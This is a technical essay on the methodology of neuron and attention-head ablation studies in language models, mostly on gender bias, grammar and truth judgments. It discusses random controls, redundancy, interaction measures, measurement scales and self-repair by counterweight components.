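*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports probabilities for 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. Ablating 20 neurons left the median prompt with 12% of its target word's original probability, whereas ablating 11 random neurons on one prompt left 99.8%. The original probabilities ranged from 81.5% to 99.9%. Reducing the lowest to 12% of its value requires the word's log-odds to fall by 3.7, while reducing the highest by the same proportion requires a fall of 8.9. Prompts that keep the same share of their original probability can therefore have undergone very different amounts of change inside the model. Some prompts kept much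 of their target probability after the ablation, which the paper attributes to redundant pathways.

### Early saturation

A curve saturates early when the first few components produce most of the effect and the rest add little. Vig and colleagues found this shape in early work on gendered pronouns. They drew two curves for the attention heads of GPT-2 small, one adding heads in order of their individual effects and the other adding them by greedy selection. On the sentences about the nurse and the farmer, ten heads were enough to match the effect of all 144. Most of the heads added later contributed little, and many reduced the effect.

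In these experiments, Vig and colleagues did not delete the chosen heads but gave them the attention weights that the same heads had when the sentence ended in "he". The plateau is therefore the effect of making all the heads attend as if the pronoun were "he", which reverses the signal rather than removing it. These curves do not show whether deleting the same ten heads would remove the bias.

The effect that the ten heads reproduce is also small. Changing "she" to "he" in the sentence itself raised GPT-2 small's bias ratio by only about 25% on average, or roughly 0.2 on the logit scale, even though the researchers had already dropped sentences with negative or very small effects. Greedy selection maximises the same quantity that the curve plots, and the researchers describe no separate test sentences, so the first part of the curve might be less steep on new sentences.

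For neurons, Vig and colleagues used prompts like "The nurse said that" and swapped values at the word "nurse". Swapping about 4% of the neurons had the same effect as swapping all of them, and 57% of these were in the word embeddings or the first layer. Swapping every neuron at that position is the same as changing the word, so the curve has to end at the total effect. The remaining 96% added no net effect because neurons that strengthened the effect cancelled out those that weakened it.

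This 4% is less surprising given how the neurons are counted. GPT-2 small has 9,984 of them, 768 in a word's embedding and 768 after each of its 12 layers. The two prompts differ in only one word, so swapping the 768 embedding neurons, 7.7% of the total, turns "nurse" into "man" and produces the whole effect. The experiment shows that about half as many well-chosen neurons are enough. It does not show that the other 96% carry no information about gender, and much of the information they carry is the same signal at a later layer.

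A curve can also flatten because the measure has reached its floor. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) ranked the MLP neurons in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models by average activation, set the top ones to zero, and measured the models' performance on medical tests. The losses below are relative to the intact models' scores.

| Neurons set to zero | Loss of medical performance | Further loss per additional 1% of neurons |
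|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 20% | 20 points |
| Top 5% | 62.6% | 10.7 points |
| All | 93% | 0.3 points |

Tanwar and colleagues conclude that a small subset of neurons carries important medical information, but the curve doesn't establish this because they don't report ablating an equal number of random neurons or testing the same ablation on non-medical tasks. Neurons with a high average activation on medical articles may be highly active on any text, and removing them could damage the model in general. The pretrained models also lost more from the 1% ablation than their medically fine-tuned versions did, which would be surprising if these neurons held mainly what the fine-tuning had added.

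Guessing probably explains part of the flattening. The intact medical models answered 72% to 80% of classification and multiple-choice questions correctly. Many of these questions have four options, so a model that guessed would score about 25%, a relative loss of 65% to 69%. The loss after removing 5% of neurons is already close to that, although the average also includes scores for written answers. To lose much more, a model would have to stop giving valid answers. There are also only two data points between 0 and 5%, and none between 5% and 100%, which is too few to show where the curve bends.

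### Steady decline and the need for a control at every size

When performance keeps falling as the set grows, many components may each contribute a little to the behaviour. But removing many components of any sort also damages the model, and this damage can grow faster than the number of components. The grammar experiments of Kryvosheieva and colleagues show this most clearly because they include random controls at three set sizes. The test sentences cover 67 phenomena, including subject-verb agreement and the agreement of words like "herself" with the noun they refer to. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, after setting residual-stream coordinates to zero in seven models.

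| Coordinates ablated | Selected | Random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |

When the share of coordinates removed rises from 1% to 5%, the damage from removing the selected coordinates doubles, while the damage from removing random coordinates rises more than sevenfold. The difference between the two shrinks by more than half, and at 5% random removal does 84% as much damage as targeted removal. Without the random control, the doubling could look like a further loss of grammatical ability. An experimenter who ran that control only at 1%, and assumed its damage would stay at 1.68 points, would attribute 13.5 points of specific damage to the selected coordinates at 5% instead of 2.45.

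The difference may shrink because the coordinates added after the first 1% have little to do with grammar, or because the network is so damaged that the choice of coordinates no longer matters. Measuring perplexity at the same set sizes would help to distinguish these explanations.

Averages can also hide large differences between models. With 1% of coordinates ablated, the fall in accuracy ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek-LLM-7B to 20.91 points in Gemma-3-4B. A curve averaged over the seven models does not describe either of these two, so experimenters should also plot each model separately.

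With a matched random control, an experiment at a single set size can show whether the ranked components affect the behaviour more than random ones, but not how the effect changes as more are removed. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) disabled 5,228 neurons chosen for their role in grammar, 1.1% of the total. The next predicted word changed to a different part of speech in 41.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% after disabling the same number of random neurons in each layer. On gendered prompts, Veloso and Schütze found that ablating random neurons had no statistically significant effect.

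### Thresholds and the order of removal

Some curves stay flat over the first few removals and then drop. Redundancy is a common cause, since a behaviour persists as long as one of several backup components remains. But the order of removal determines where the drop appears, and a different order can make it disappear.

The earlier example of five attention heads shows this. A and B take part in the same computation, while D and E each compensate when the other is removed. The logit difference starts at 1.98, and the table shows how much remains as heads are removed in two different orders.

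| Heads removed | Order A, B, C, D, E | Order D, E, A, C, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.88 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −0.32 |
| 4 | 0.48 | −0.82 |
| 5 | −0.92 | −0.92 |

The first order comes from ranking the heads by their individual effects. An experimenter who stopped after four heads would see the curve levelling off near 0.5 and might conclude that the rest of the bias lies elsewhere in the model. Removing the fifth head then causes the largest drop. In the second order, most of the fall comes early and the curve flattens towards the end. Both curves end at the same value because the same set of heads has been removed by then.

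Shilov and colleagues studied six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". They first zeroed nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers. They then removed the six neurons in all 64 combinations, which covers every possible order of removal. For each combination, they averaged the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions over 100 prompts. Each neuron is in a different layer, so the table identifies them by layer number.

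| Neurons removed | Number removed | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.06 |
| Any single neuron | 1 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 2 | 0.65 |
| Layers 5, 12 and 14 | 3 | 2.20 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 4 | 0.07 |
| All except layers 5 and 12 | 4 | about 0.2 |
| All except layer 14 | 5 | 0.68 |
| All | 6 | 4.56 |

Removing the neurons in layers 5 and 14 does more damage to the prediction than removing four others. If an experimenter starts with the neurons in layers 14, 5 and 12, in that order, the damage begins to increase at the second removal. If the neurons in layers 5 and 14 come last, the damage stays flat through the fourth removal, and most of the increase comes at the sixth. Removing the layer 14 neuron alone changes almost nothing, so a ranking by individual ablation would miss it, even though it preserves most of the prediction when it is the only one of these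 neurons left.

These results come from a reduced model and from prompts on which the group had already passed tests of necessity and sufficiency. In the intact model, other neurons in the same layers might compensate for some of the removals, so the threshold could come after more neurons are removed. Ablating all six neurons also had a large effect in the intact model, while ablating six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged.

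A sudden drop can also occur without redundancy, when an essential component is ranked late. Shilov and colleagues studied another group of neurons, seven that help to copy a name from earlier in the prompt, and found that removing one of them raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. If this neuron were ranked fifth, the curve would stay flat and then drop sharply, even though no other neuron had been backing it up. The experimenter can distinguish the two cases by ablating the fifth component alone, which changes the prediction if the component is essential but hardly changes it if the component is one of several backups. Removing the same components in a few random orders also shows how much of the curve's shape comes from the ranking.

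### Reversal

Removing more components can also push a model past the point of having no preference, so that it prefers the opposite answer. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) observed this in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a memory forward. Their 20 Italian models, each with 1,300 units, were trained on the same text from different random starting weights. The models had to choose a singular or plural verb after phrases such as "the boys next to the woman", where the noun nearest the verb can mislead the model.

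The researchers zeroed each unit alone, ranked the units by the damage this caused, and then zeroed the top k together for k from 1 to 10. On sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun between it and the verb, average performance fell to chance at k = 2, and every model reached chance before the fourth unit was zeroed. At larger k, all 20 models fell below chance, choosing the singular verb more often than the correct plural one.

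If the ablation had only removed the subject's number, and the models had no other preference, performance would have fallen only to chance. Lakretz and colleagues explain the drop below chance by a default bias towards the singular, which determines the models' choice once the plural signal is gone. The intervening noun was also singular and might have contributed. But the models did better throughout when a singular subject was followed by a plural noun, which supports a singular default.

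A similar experiment tested whether an adjective agreed with the gender of a distant noun. After three units were removed, performance was 0.56 when a feminine noun followed a masculine subject and 0.52 in the opposite case (chance is 0.5). Performance did not fall below chance in either case as more units were removed, so these models seem to have had no comparable default for gender. By contrast, the transformer of Bushnaq and colleagues seems to default to the male pronoun.

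The units had similar roles across models, and their direct influence on the verb weakened with rank, which fits how the curves flatten after the first few units. However, the researchers ranked and tested units on the same task, so k may be slightly too low. The curves also apply only to agreement across an intervening phrase. In an earlier English network, ablating the two most important units left short-distance agreement intact, because other units carry a noun's number for a few words. A curve for short sentences could have been nearly flat in the same model.

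A reversal can come from the replacement value rather than from a default. Setting a component to zero can push its signal past the neutral point, as with the neuron whose activation was 4 after "nurse" and 1 after "man", and a counterfactual swap is designed to reverse the signal. If "he" overtakes "she" after a zero ablation, the experimenter can repeat the ablation with each component set to the midpoint of its values on the two prompts. A default becomes the more likely explanation if "he" still leads, but if the lead disappears, the replacement value caused the reversal.

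## Why the effect of a set differs from the sum of its members' effects

The effect of ablating a set of components can be much smaller or larger than the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone. The two would be equal if every component had a fixed effect. For the two groups of sycophancy heads in *Gotta Catch them all*, the joint effect ranged from 17% to 148% of the sum of the individual effects. Some of the discrepancy comes from how components work together, and some from the scale used to measure the output.

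### Measuring an interaction

With two components, A and B, an experimenter can run four versions of the model: one with both intact, one with only A, one with only B, and one with neither. With f for the target behaviour in each version, the interaction between A and B is

I = f(both) − f(only A) − f(only B) + f(neither)

A pair is additive if I is zero. It is redundant if I is negative, which happens when either component alone can provide most of the pair's contribution to the behaviour. It is synergistic if I is positive, which happens when each component's contribution depends on the other. The earlier example of five attention heads, where the logit difference between "she" and "he" starts at 1.98, contains all three kinds of pair.

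| Pair | Both intact | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (B uses A's output) | 1.98 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.08 | +0.60 |
| A and C (unconnected) | 1.98 | 1.48 | 1.18 | 0.68 | 0 |
| D and E (each compensates for the other) | 1.98 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 0.48 | −1.30 |

With D for the fall in f after an ablation, the definition implies that

D(A and B) = D(A) + D(B) − I

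Ablating a redundant pair of components does more damage than the sum of their individual effects, and ablating a synergistic pair does less. The pattern reverses when an experimenter starts with both components ablated and restores them, because restoring either half of a redundant pair already recovers most of the behaviour. A joint effect larger than the sum can therefore mean redundancy in a study that removes components and synergy in a study that restores them.

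Measuring how pairs of components interact is not enough to determine the effect of ablating a larger set. Ten components form 45 pairs but 1,013 groups of two or more, and each group can have an interaction that does not follow from the effects of its smaller subgroups.

### How the scale changes the answer

A small example from Bushnaq and colleagues shows how much the comparison between a set's effect and the sum of its members' effects depends on the scale. After "< u , v", their four-layer model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Two rank-one weight pieces, one in the layer 3 MLP and one in the layer 2 MLP, have the largest direct influence on this prediction. Ablating the layer 3 piece lowers the probability to 0.158, ablating the layer 2 piece lowers it to 0.243, and ablating both lowers it to 0.046, with other delimiters gaining much of the lost probability.

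The two individual drops in probability are 0.389 and 0.304. Their sum, 0.693, is more than the starting probability, and a probability cannot fall below zero, so the combined drop must be smaller than the sum. Log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), have no lower limit. The table gives the change in log-odds, in probability and in the logarithm of the probability, which a model's training loss is based on.

| Scale | Layer 3 piece | Layer 2 piece | Sum | Both pieces | I |
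|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | −0.389 | −0.304 | −0.693 | −0.501 | +0.19 |
| Log-probability | −1.24 | −0.81 | −2.05 | −2.48 | −0.42 |
| Log-odds | −1.86 | −1.32 | −3.19 | −3.22 | −0.03 |

Whether the pair is synergistic, redundant or almost exactly additive depends on the scale used to compare the same four measurements. If the effects added on the log-odds scale, the probability after both ablations would be 0.048, and the measured probability is 0.046.

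Log-odds are the natural choice for studying how a model combines its components, because components add their outputs to the residual stream. If the two components only added fixed amounts to the bracket's logit, their changes in log-odds would add exactly. The logit difference between "she" and "he" has the same advantage. A claim that two components interact means little without the scale on which their effects were measured.

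Near-additivity also doesn't show that two components are unconnected. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the layer 2 piece influences the bracket partly through layer 3, where it feeds pieces that drive the layer 3 piece. Removing it should weaken the layer 3 piece as well, which would make the pair synergistic. Either this link is weak on this prompt or some other interaction offsets it, and one pair of ablations on one prompt is not enough to determine which.

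### Redundant voting

The six neurons that promote vowel-initial words after "an" in Llama-3.1-8B look like a clear case of redundancy. In the subset tests described earlier, Shilov and colleagues ablated nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers. Even then, ablating any one of the six hardly changed the KL divergence, which reached 4.56 only when all six were ablated.

Other neurons can replace the layer 14 neuron in a small group, even though it preserves the most when it is the only one left. The neurons in layers 5 and 12 together give a divergence of about 0.2, which is as good as or better than the divergence from pairing the layer 14 neuron with the one in layer 2, 12 or 13. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, meaning that the neurons contribute unequally but can partly substitute for one another.

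Votes can be redundant for the result of an election even though every vote adds exactly one to the count. The same may be true here, because KL divergence measures the result. Let v be the log-odds of vowel-initial words against all other tokens, and suppose that the intact model gives vowel-initial words practically all the probability. If an ablation changes only v, then

KL = −ln p(vowel-initial word) = ln(1 + e^(−v))

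The model can lose half of a large margin with little change in the divergence, which is practically zero at v = 8 and only 0.02 at v = 4. The divergence reaches 0.69 at v = 0, and below that it grows by roughly 1 for every further loss of 1 in v.

Five of the divergences reported earlier are enough to estimate what each neuron would contribute if their contributions were additive. Without any of the six neurons, v would be about −4.5. The layer 14 neuron would add 4.6, the layer 5 neuron 3.9, the layer 12 neuron 2.2, and the other three a total of 2.5. These estimates predict the results for other subsets.

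| Neurons present | Predicted v | Predicted KL | Measured KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 8.6 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| All except layer 14 | 4.0 | 0.02 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 3.9 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Layers 12 and 14 | 2.2 | 0.10 | about 0.2 or more |

The divergence of 0.06 with all six present comes from ablating the rest of the six layers, so the first three predictions fit well. The last is too low by about half. The calculation is rough, since the measured values are averages over 100 prompts, but it shows that most of the pattern could arise without any neuron responding to the loss of another. To find out whether any neuron does respond this way, an experimenter would have to measure the log-odds of vowel-initial words for each of the 64 subsets. Either way, someone who only wants to remove the behaviour has to ablate several of the neurons before the model's predictions change.

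KL divergence also measures how far predictions move but not in which direction, so it can fall as an experimenter removes more neurons. On a broader sample of prompts ending in "an", ablating the six neurons in the otherwise intact model gave a median divergence of 4.99. Also ablating nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers, about 86,000 more, reduced it to 3.15. Once the six were gone, the other neurons were presumably pushing the predictions further from the original ones. Additive effects with opposite signs would be enough to produce this result.

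Other groups are much less tolerant of ablation. In the group of seven that helps to copy a name, ablating one neuron was enough to raise the divergence to 7.37. This neuron is essential, but we can't tell from that figure whether it is synergistic with the other six. The group would be synergistic if the neuron needed the others to copy the name, but the others would be nearly irrelevant if it could do so alone. Calculating I to settle this requires a run with only that neuron present as well as the run without it.

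Shilov and colleagues expect groups of neurons to differ in this way. In some groups, the neurons may carry out successive steps of a computation and so depend on one another. In others, they may reinforce the same direction in the residual stream across several layers, which would produce the kind of surplus seen after "an".

### Synergy between neurons in GPT-2

The best-known claim of synergy for gendered pronouns comes from Vig and colleagues, who compared the sum of the effects of swapping each component individually with the effect of swapping all of them together. For neurons, each effect is the average proportional change in p(he)/p(she). The last column of the table gives the joint effect on a logarithmic scale.

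| Model | Sum of individual effects | Joint effect | ln(1 + joint effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 6.8 | 130.9 | 4.9 |
| GPT-2 small | 4.0 | 112.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.5 | 116.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.1 | 96.9 | 4.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.9 | 225.2 | 5.4 |

The joint effect is 19 to 78 times the sum, and Vig and colleagues conclude that the neurons combine synergistically. However, proportional changes multiply, so the joint effect can exceed the sum even when the neurons do not interact on the logit scale. Suppose 100 neurons each raise the ratio by 4%, and each adds the same amount to the logit difference whatever the others do. Their individual effects sum to 4.0, as in GPT-2 small, while their joint effect is 1.04¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 49.5.

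Taking logarithms removes most of the gap. For GPT-2 small, the joint effect becomes 4.7, compared with a sum of at most about 4.0. For DistilGPT-2, the sum becomes larger than the joint effect. The conversion is only approximate because averages of ratios depend heavily on the prompts with the largest changes.

Some real synergy may remain. Swapping the 768 embedding coordinates together already produces the whole joint effect. If the effects were additive, including the coordinates in later layers, which repeat much of the same signal, would therefore raise the sum well above the joint effect. In GPT-2 small, however, the sum over all 13 sets of coordinates is slightly below the joint effect, even on the logarithmic scale. A possible explanation is that a single coordinate from "man" has little influence while the other 767 still represent "nurse".

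Vig and colleagues found almost no interaction between attention heads. The sum of the individual effects differed from the joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model, and they conclude that heads work largely independently. However, the total effect was only about 25% in GPT-2 small, compared with a more than hundredfold increase in the neuron experiments. Almost any smooth function is close to a straight line over a small enough range, so the effects of small interventions nearly add up whatever the mechanism. The difference between heads and neurons may therefore reflect the size of the intervention as much as the kind of component. Interactions of opposite sign could also cancel in a total over all the heads.

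### Self-repair

Ablating a component also changes what later components contribute. If they partly offset the loss, which researchers call self-repair, the measured effect is smaller than the component's direct contribution, and the experimenter underestimates its importance.

Ahmad and colleagues review the main earlier findings. Wang and colleagues identified the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. When they ablated the heads that supply the right name, backup heads took over, and heads that had suppressed the name did so less. McGrath and colleagues observed similar compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect. In the most systematic study, Rushing and Nanda attributed this compensation, also called self-repair, partly to normalisation and partly to a small number of neurons in late layers. They concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a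 single explanation.

Just before the final matrix, normalisation divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a component with a large output can shrink the stream, so the model divides what remains by a smaller number. If the size falls from 10 to 9, every remaining contribution to the logits grows by 11%, even though the other components' outputs are unchanged.

The compensating neurons and heads are harder to interpret. In GPT-2 small, McDougall and colleagues found a head that lowers the logit of whichever token the model is about to predict. If an experimenter ablates an earlier head that promotes "she", this later head suppresses "she" less. The logit of "she" then falls less than expected, even though no other component has taken over the ablated head's work. A single ablation cannot show whether a backup component became active or a suppressing component became weaker.

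### Counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues separate these two possibilities by varying the ablation strength λ, where +1 leaves a component's signal alone, 0 removes it and −1 swaps in the value from the partner prompt. A backup that switches on should contribute a constant amount until the signal has weakened past some threshold, and then contribute more. An opponent that responds in proportion to the signal should produce a straight line. The law that they propose is

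E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here E_r(λ) is the contribution of a later component r to the correct answer when an earlier component has strength λ. It is measured as the fall in the logit margin when r is given the value it takes on the partner prompt. The intercept own_r is what r contributes when the earlier component carries no signal, and the slope γ_r is how strongly that contribution depends on the signal. A component r is called a counterweight if γ_r is negative and a relay if it is positive.

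When Gemma-2-9B judges whether a statement is true or false, one counterweight is a neuron in layer 38 associated with the word "wrong". Two earlier neurons, the core, carry just over half of the preference for the correct answer. Summed over a true statement and its false partner, the later neuron's contribution is −2.14 in the intact model, so it opposes the correct answers. When the core neurons swap values between the two statements (λ = −1), its contribution becomes +1.09. A line through these two points has an intercept of −0.52 and a slope of −1.61, so removing the core's signal without reversing it (λ = 0) would reduce the later neuron's opposition from 2.14 to 0.52 and restore 1.61 of the lost margin.

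This slope is also an interaction in the sense defined earlier. With c for the core, E_r(+1) is f(both) − f(only c), and E_r(0) is f(only r) − f(neither), so

I = E_r(+1) − E_r(0) = γ_r

The interaction between a counterweight and the core is therefore negative, like that of a redundant pair. A negative interaction is not enough to identify a backup, because the component may be a counterweight, which works against the core in the intact model and may be unable to replace it.

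Ahmad and colleagues tested the law on 81 directions, mostly single neurons and pieces of attention heads, in four models. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. A reliable slope shows that a direction depends on the core, but not that the dependence is linear.

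The better evidence for a straight line comes from strengths left out of the fit. The researchers fitted each line at λ = +1, 0 and −1, then measured the response at +½ and −½. The median prediction error was 9% of a direction's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance in each model. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well. The fit also needs separate intercepts for true and false statements. With a single intercept, the lines for Mistral predicted the held-out values worse than a constant would.

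When λ is outside the range from −1 to +1, the response usually flattens, and only ten of the 68 directions kept following their straight lines. Extending the Gemma neuron's line to λ = −7 gives a contribution of about 10.8, but the measured value was 3.9. Some of the most striking changes occur only at such extreme strengths. The contribution of the strongest counterweight in Qwen2.5-7B went from −5.7 to +8.7 over the full range, but at λ = −1 it was still about −1.0, opposing the correct answer.

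### What counterweights do to the effect of a set

Counterweights make individual components look less important, but if they respond linearly, they don't make the effects of earlier components interact. Suppose two neurons each add 1.0 directly to the logit difference between "she" and "he", and a counterweight subtracts 0.3 in response to each. Ablating either neuron lowers the logit difference by 0.7, and ablating both lowers it by 1.4, the sum of the two individual effects.

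The sum of the individual effects differs from the effect of the set when the set includes the counterweight. Ablating the counterweight alone raises the logit difference by 0.6, so the three individual effects sum to a fall of 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.8. Ablating all three components together lowers the logit difference by 1.4, because the counterweight has no effect once the two neurons are ablated. An experimenter who excluded the counterweight because ablating it alone raises the logit difference would get the same result with a smaller set.

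The sum is also inaccurate when the response is not linear. Ahmad and colleagues report that, at least at low strengths, swapping both core neurons together moved the counterweights by more than the sum of the two separate swaps. This was true in Mistral-7B at λ = −1 and λ = −3, but in their figures for Gemma the joint effect was smaller than the sum. At λ = −1, the joint swap changed the average contribution of 12 opposing directions by 0.43, while the separate swaps changed it by 0.34 and 0.13, a sum of 0.47. The shortfall was larger at greater strengths. A linear estimate is therefore only approximate when more than one earlier component changes, and whether it is too high or too low depends on the model.

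The amount of compensation also varies widely. At λ = −1, giving the Gemma counterweight its value from the partner prompt removed 31% of the remaining margin on true statements. The same test on the leading counterweight in Llama-3-8B removed 1.7%.

### One mechanism or several

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has one explanation, a dependence between components that exists before any ablation. Several of their results fit this. The same directions respond in the pretrained versions of all four models, so instruction tuning did not create the effect. The weights alone also partly predict the size of a slope. In each model, directions whose input weights align more closely with the core's output tend to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. However, this alignment correlates about equally well with a direction's contribution in the intact model, and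 it does not predict whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay.

Their result most relevant to the earlier findings comes from the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues had described backup heads. Of the ten heads that the intervention could reach, seven followed the law and three remain unexplained. All seven were counterweights. In these cases, the apparent switching on of backup heads was at least partly a change in influence that the heads already had.

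The evidence is also narrow, because the main experiments cover a single task with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because the tokens each one most strongly promoted or suppressed included words related to truth or falsity. They chose them from the weights alone, before running any intervention, which guards against picking directions that happened to fit. But the 52 counterweights and 16 relays are not a representative sample of a model's components, and nobody has shown that gendered pronouns have counterweights of the same kind.

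The disagreement with Rushing and Nanda is largely about normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation's rescaling step explained at most 4.5% of the change for one strong counterweight in each of three models. Rescaling also cannot turn opposition into support, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number. But Ahmad and colleagues replace the core's signal with another of similar or greater size, so their intervention need not shrink the residual stream. They accept that normalisation has a real effect when an experimenter deletes a component.

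Counterweights are therefore a good explanation for much of the compensation that follows a swap, but Rushing and Nanda's view that self-repair has several causes remains safer for zero and mean ablation. An experimenter can measure how much normalisation contributes by repeating the ablation with the rescaling factor fixed at its value in the intact model. Any compensation that disappears came from the rescaling, and the rest came from components whose outputs changed.

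## Which outputs gain probability when the target output loses it

A model's output probabilities sum to one, so when an ablation makes a target word such as "she" less likely, other words must become more likely. Part of their gain would follow from any fall in the probability of "she". The rest depends on what the ablated components contributed, and an experimenter has to separate the two before drawing conclusions from which words gained probability.

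### The proportional baseline

Suppose an ablation lowers the target word's logit by δ and leaves every other logit unchanged. If the target's probability was p, every other token's probability grows by the same factor:

1 / (1 − p(1 − e^(−δ)))

The factor is the same for all of them because they share one softmax denominator, which shrinks when the target's term in it shrinks.

On the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "she" a probability of 22.4%. With δ = 2, the factor is 1/(1 − 0.224 × 0.865), or about 1.24. "She" falls to 3.8%, and "he" rises from 3.1% to 3.8%. The two pronouns are now almost equally likely, but of the 18.6 percentage points that "she" lost, only 0.7 went to "he" and the other 17.9 went to the rest of the vocabulary. Even if the ablation removed "she" completely, "he" would reach only 4.0%, because the factor cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), which is about 1.29 here.

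The experimenter doesn't need to know δ to work out the factor. If the target's probability after the ablation is p′, the factor equals (1 − p′)/(1 − p). A specific substitution is a departure from this baseline, and a simple measure of it for any other token t is

R(t) = [ P′(t) / P(t) ] / [ (1 − p′) / (1 − p) ]

where P(t) and P′(t) are the token's probabilities before and after the ablation. A token with R = 1 gained exactly its proportional share. A higher value means that the ablation favoured the token over the other alternatives, and a lower value means the opposite.

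The table compares three invented ablations of the nurse prompt with a real prompt change by Vig and colleagues, who replaced "nurse" with "man".

| Change | "she" | "he" | All other tokens | R for "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 3.1% | 74.5% | – |
| Logit of "she" falls by 2 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 92.4% | 1.0 |
| Logit of "she" falls by 1, logit of "he" rises by 1 | 9.0% | 9.2% | 81.7% | 2.5 |
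| Both logits fall by 2 | 3.9% | 0.5% | 95.6% | 0.14 |
| "nurse" becomes "man" | 2.4% | 31.5% | 66.1% | 8.1 |

Changing the noun shows how this model's output probabilities shift when gender is completely reversed. "He" gained 28.4 points, more than "she" lost, so other tokens also became less likely. An ablation that also brings "she" down to a few per cent but leaves "he" at 3.8% has a quite different effect.

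Real components can produce any of these patterns, since a component's output vector affects many logits at once. Veloso and Schütze list several neurons in Olmo-7B that influence pronoun predictions. One in layer 29 raises the logits of "she" and "her" and lowers those of "he" and "his" when its activation is positive, so removing it would directly favour "he" over "she". Another, in layer 28, raises the logits of "they", "he" and "she" together, so removing it would favour words that are not pronouns. The pronoun neurons they list for Llama-3.1-8B mainly separate "he" from "him" or "his", a difference of grammatical case. Ablating all of these as "gender neurons" would remove several kinds of information.

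### Ablating gender neurons

The most detailed evidence on replacements comes from GKnow, a benchmark that Veloso and Schütze built to compare stereotypical with factual gender. They used 6,294 of its 91,490 prompts to rank neurons and 698 for testing. Each prompt has a subject and a kind of word to predict, such as a pronoun ("The nurse is nice, isn't") or a gender ("The gender of the nurturing person is? Answer:"). The subjects are occupations or character traits in stereotypical prompts, and words such as "sister", first names, or explicit descriptions such as "the female person" in factual ones.

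For these two kinds of prompt, the researchers compared the expected word with the word for the opposite gender and a neutral option ("they" for pronouns and "person" for gender). They ranked neurons by integrated gradients on the stereotypical gender prompts, then set the top 10 or 50 to zero. The table gives the average share of each option, in per cent.

| Model | Neurons zeroed | Stereotypical: expected / opposite / neutral | Factual: expected / opposite / neutral |
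|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 67.66 / 28.90 / 3.43 | 91.49 / 7.17 / 1.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 63.59 / 26.38 / 10.03 | 90.12 / 7.92 / 1.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 47.03 / 23.81 / 29.16 | 79.86 / 12.38 / 7.77 |
| Olmo-7B | 0 | 63.66 / 26.62 / 9.72 | 90.07 / 7.95 / 1.98 |
| Olmo-7B | 10 | 56.29 / 29.15 / 14.55 | 85.52 / 11.37 / 3.12 |
| Olmo-7B | 50 | 56.26 / 31.11 / 12.63 | 82.80 / 13.49 / 3.71 |

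Removing 50 selected neurons from Llama lowered the expected word's share on stereotypical prompts by 20.6 points and the opposite gender's share by 5.1, while the neutral option's share rose by 25.7. Zeroing 50 random neurons changed none of the three shares by more than 0.02 points, so the shift depended on which neurons the researchers chose.

The preferred answers changed in the same way. The percentages that Veloso and Schütze report are consistent with 80 stereotypical test prompts. The intact Llama model preferred the expected word on 63 of these, the opposite word on 17 and the neutral option on none. After the ablation, it preferred the expected word on 42, the opposite word on 14 and the neutral option on 24. The ablation therefore made the model less likely to prefer either gendered word, including the one that contradicts the stereotype.

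Two simple baselines make the pattern in the shares clearer. In the first, only the expected word's logit falls, by enough to match its measured share. In the second, the logits of both gendered words fall by the same amount, enough to match the neutral option's measured share. The baseline figures are approximate because they are calculated from averages over prompts.

| Stereotypical prompts, 50 neurons zeroed | Expected | Opposite | Neutral |
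|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, measured | 47.0 | 23.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama, if only the expected word fell | 47.0 | 47.4 | 5.6 |
| Llama, if both gendered words fell equally | 49.6 | 21.2 | 29.2 |
| Olmo, measured | 56.3 | 31.1 | 12.6 |
| Olmo, if only the expected word fell | 56.3 | 32.0 | 11.7 |
| Olmo, if both gendered words fell equally | 61.6 | 25.8 | 12.6 |

In Llama, both gendered words lost probability almost equally. Its top neurons seem to have contributed mostly to producing a gendered word, and only slightly to choosing between the genders. This fits how the researchers ranked the neurons, by their effect on the expected word's probability rather than on its lead over the opposite word. In Olmo, the two alternatives gained the probability the expected word lost in almost proportional shares, so there is little sign that either one specifically replaced it.

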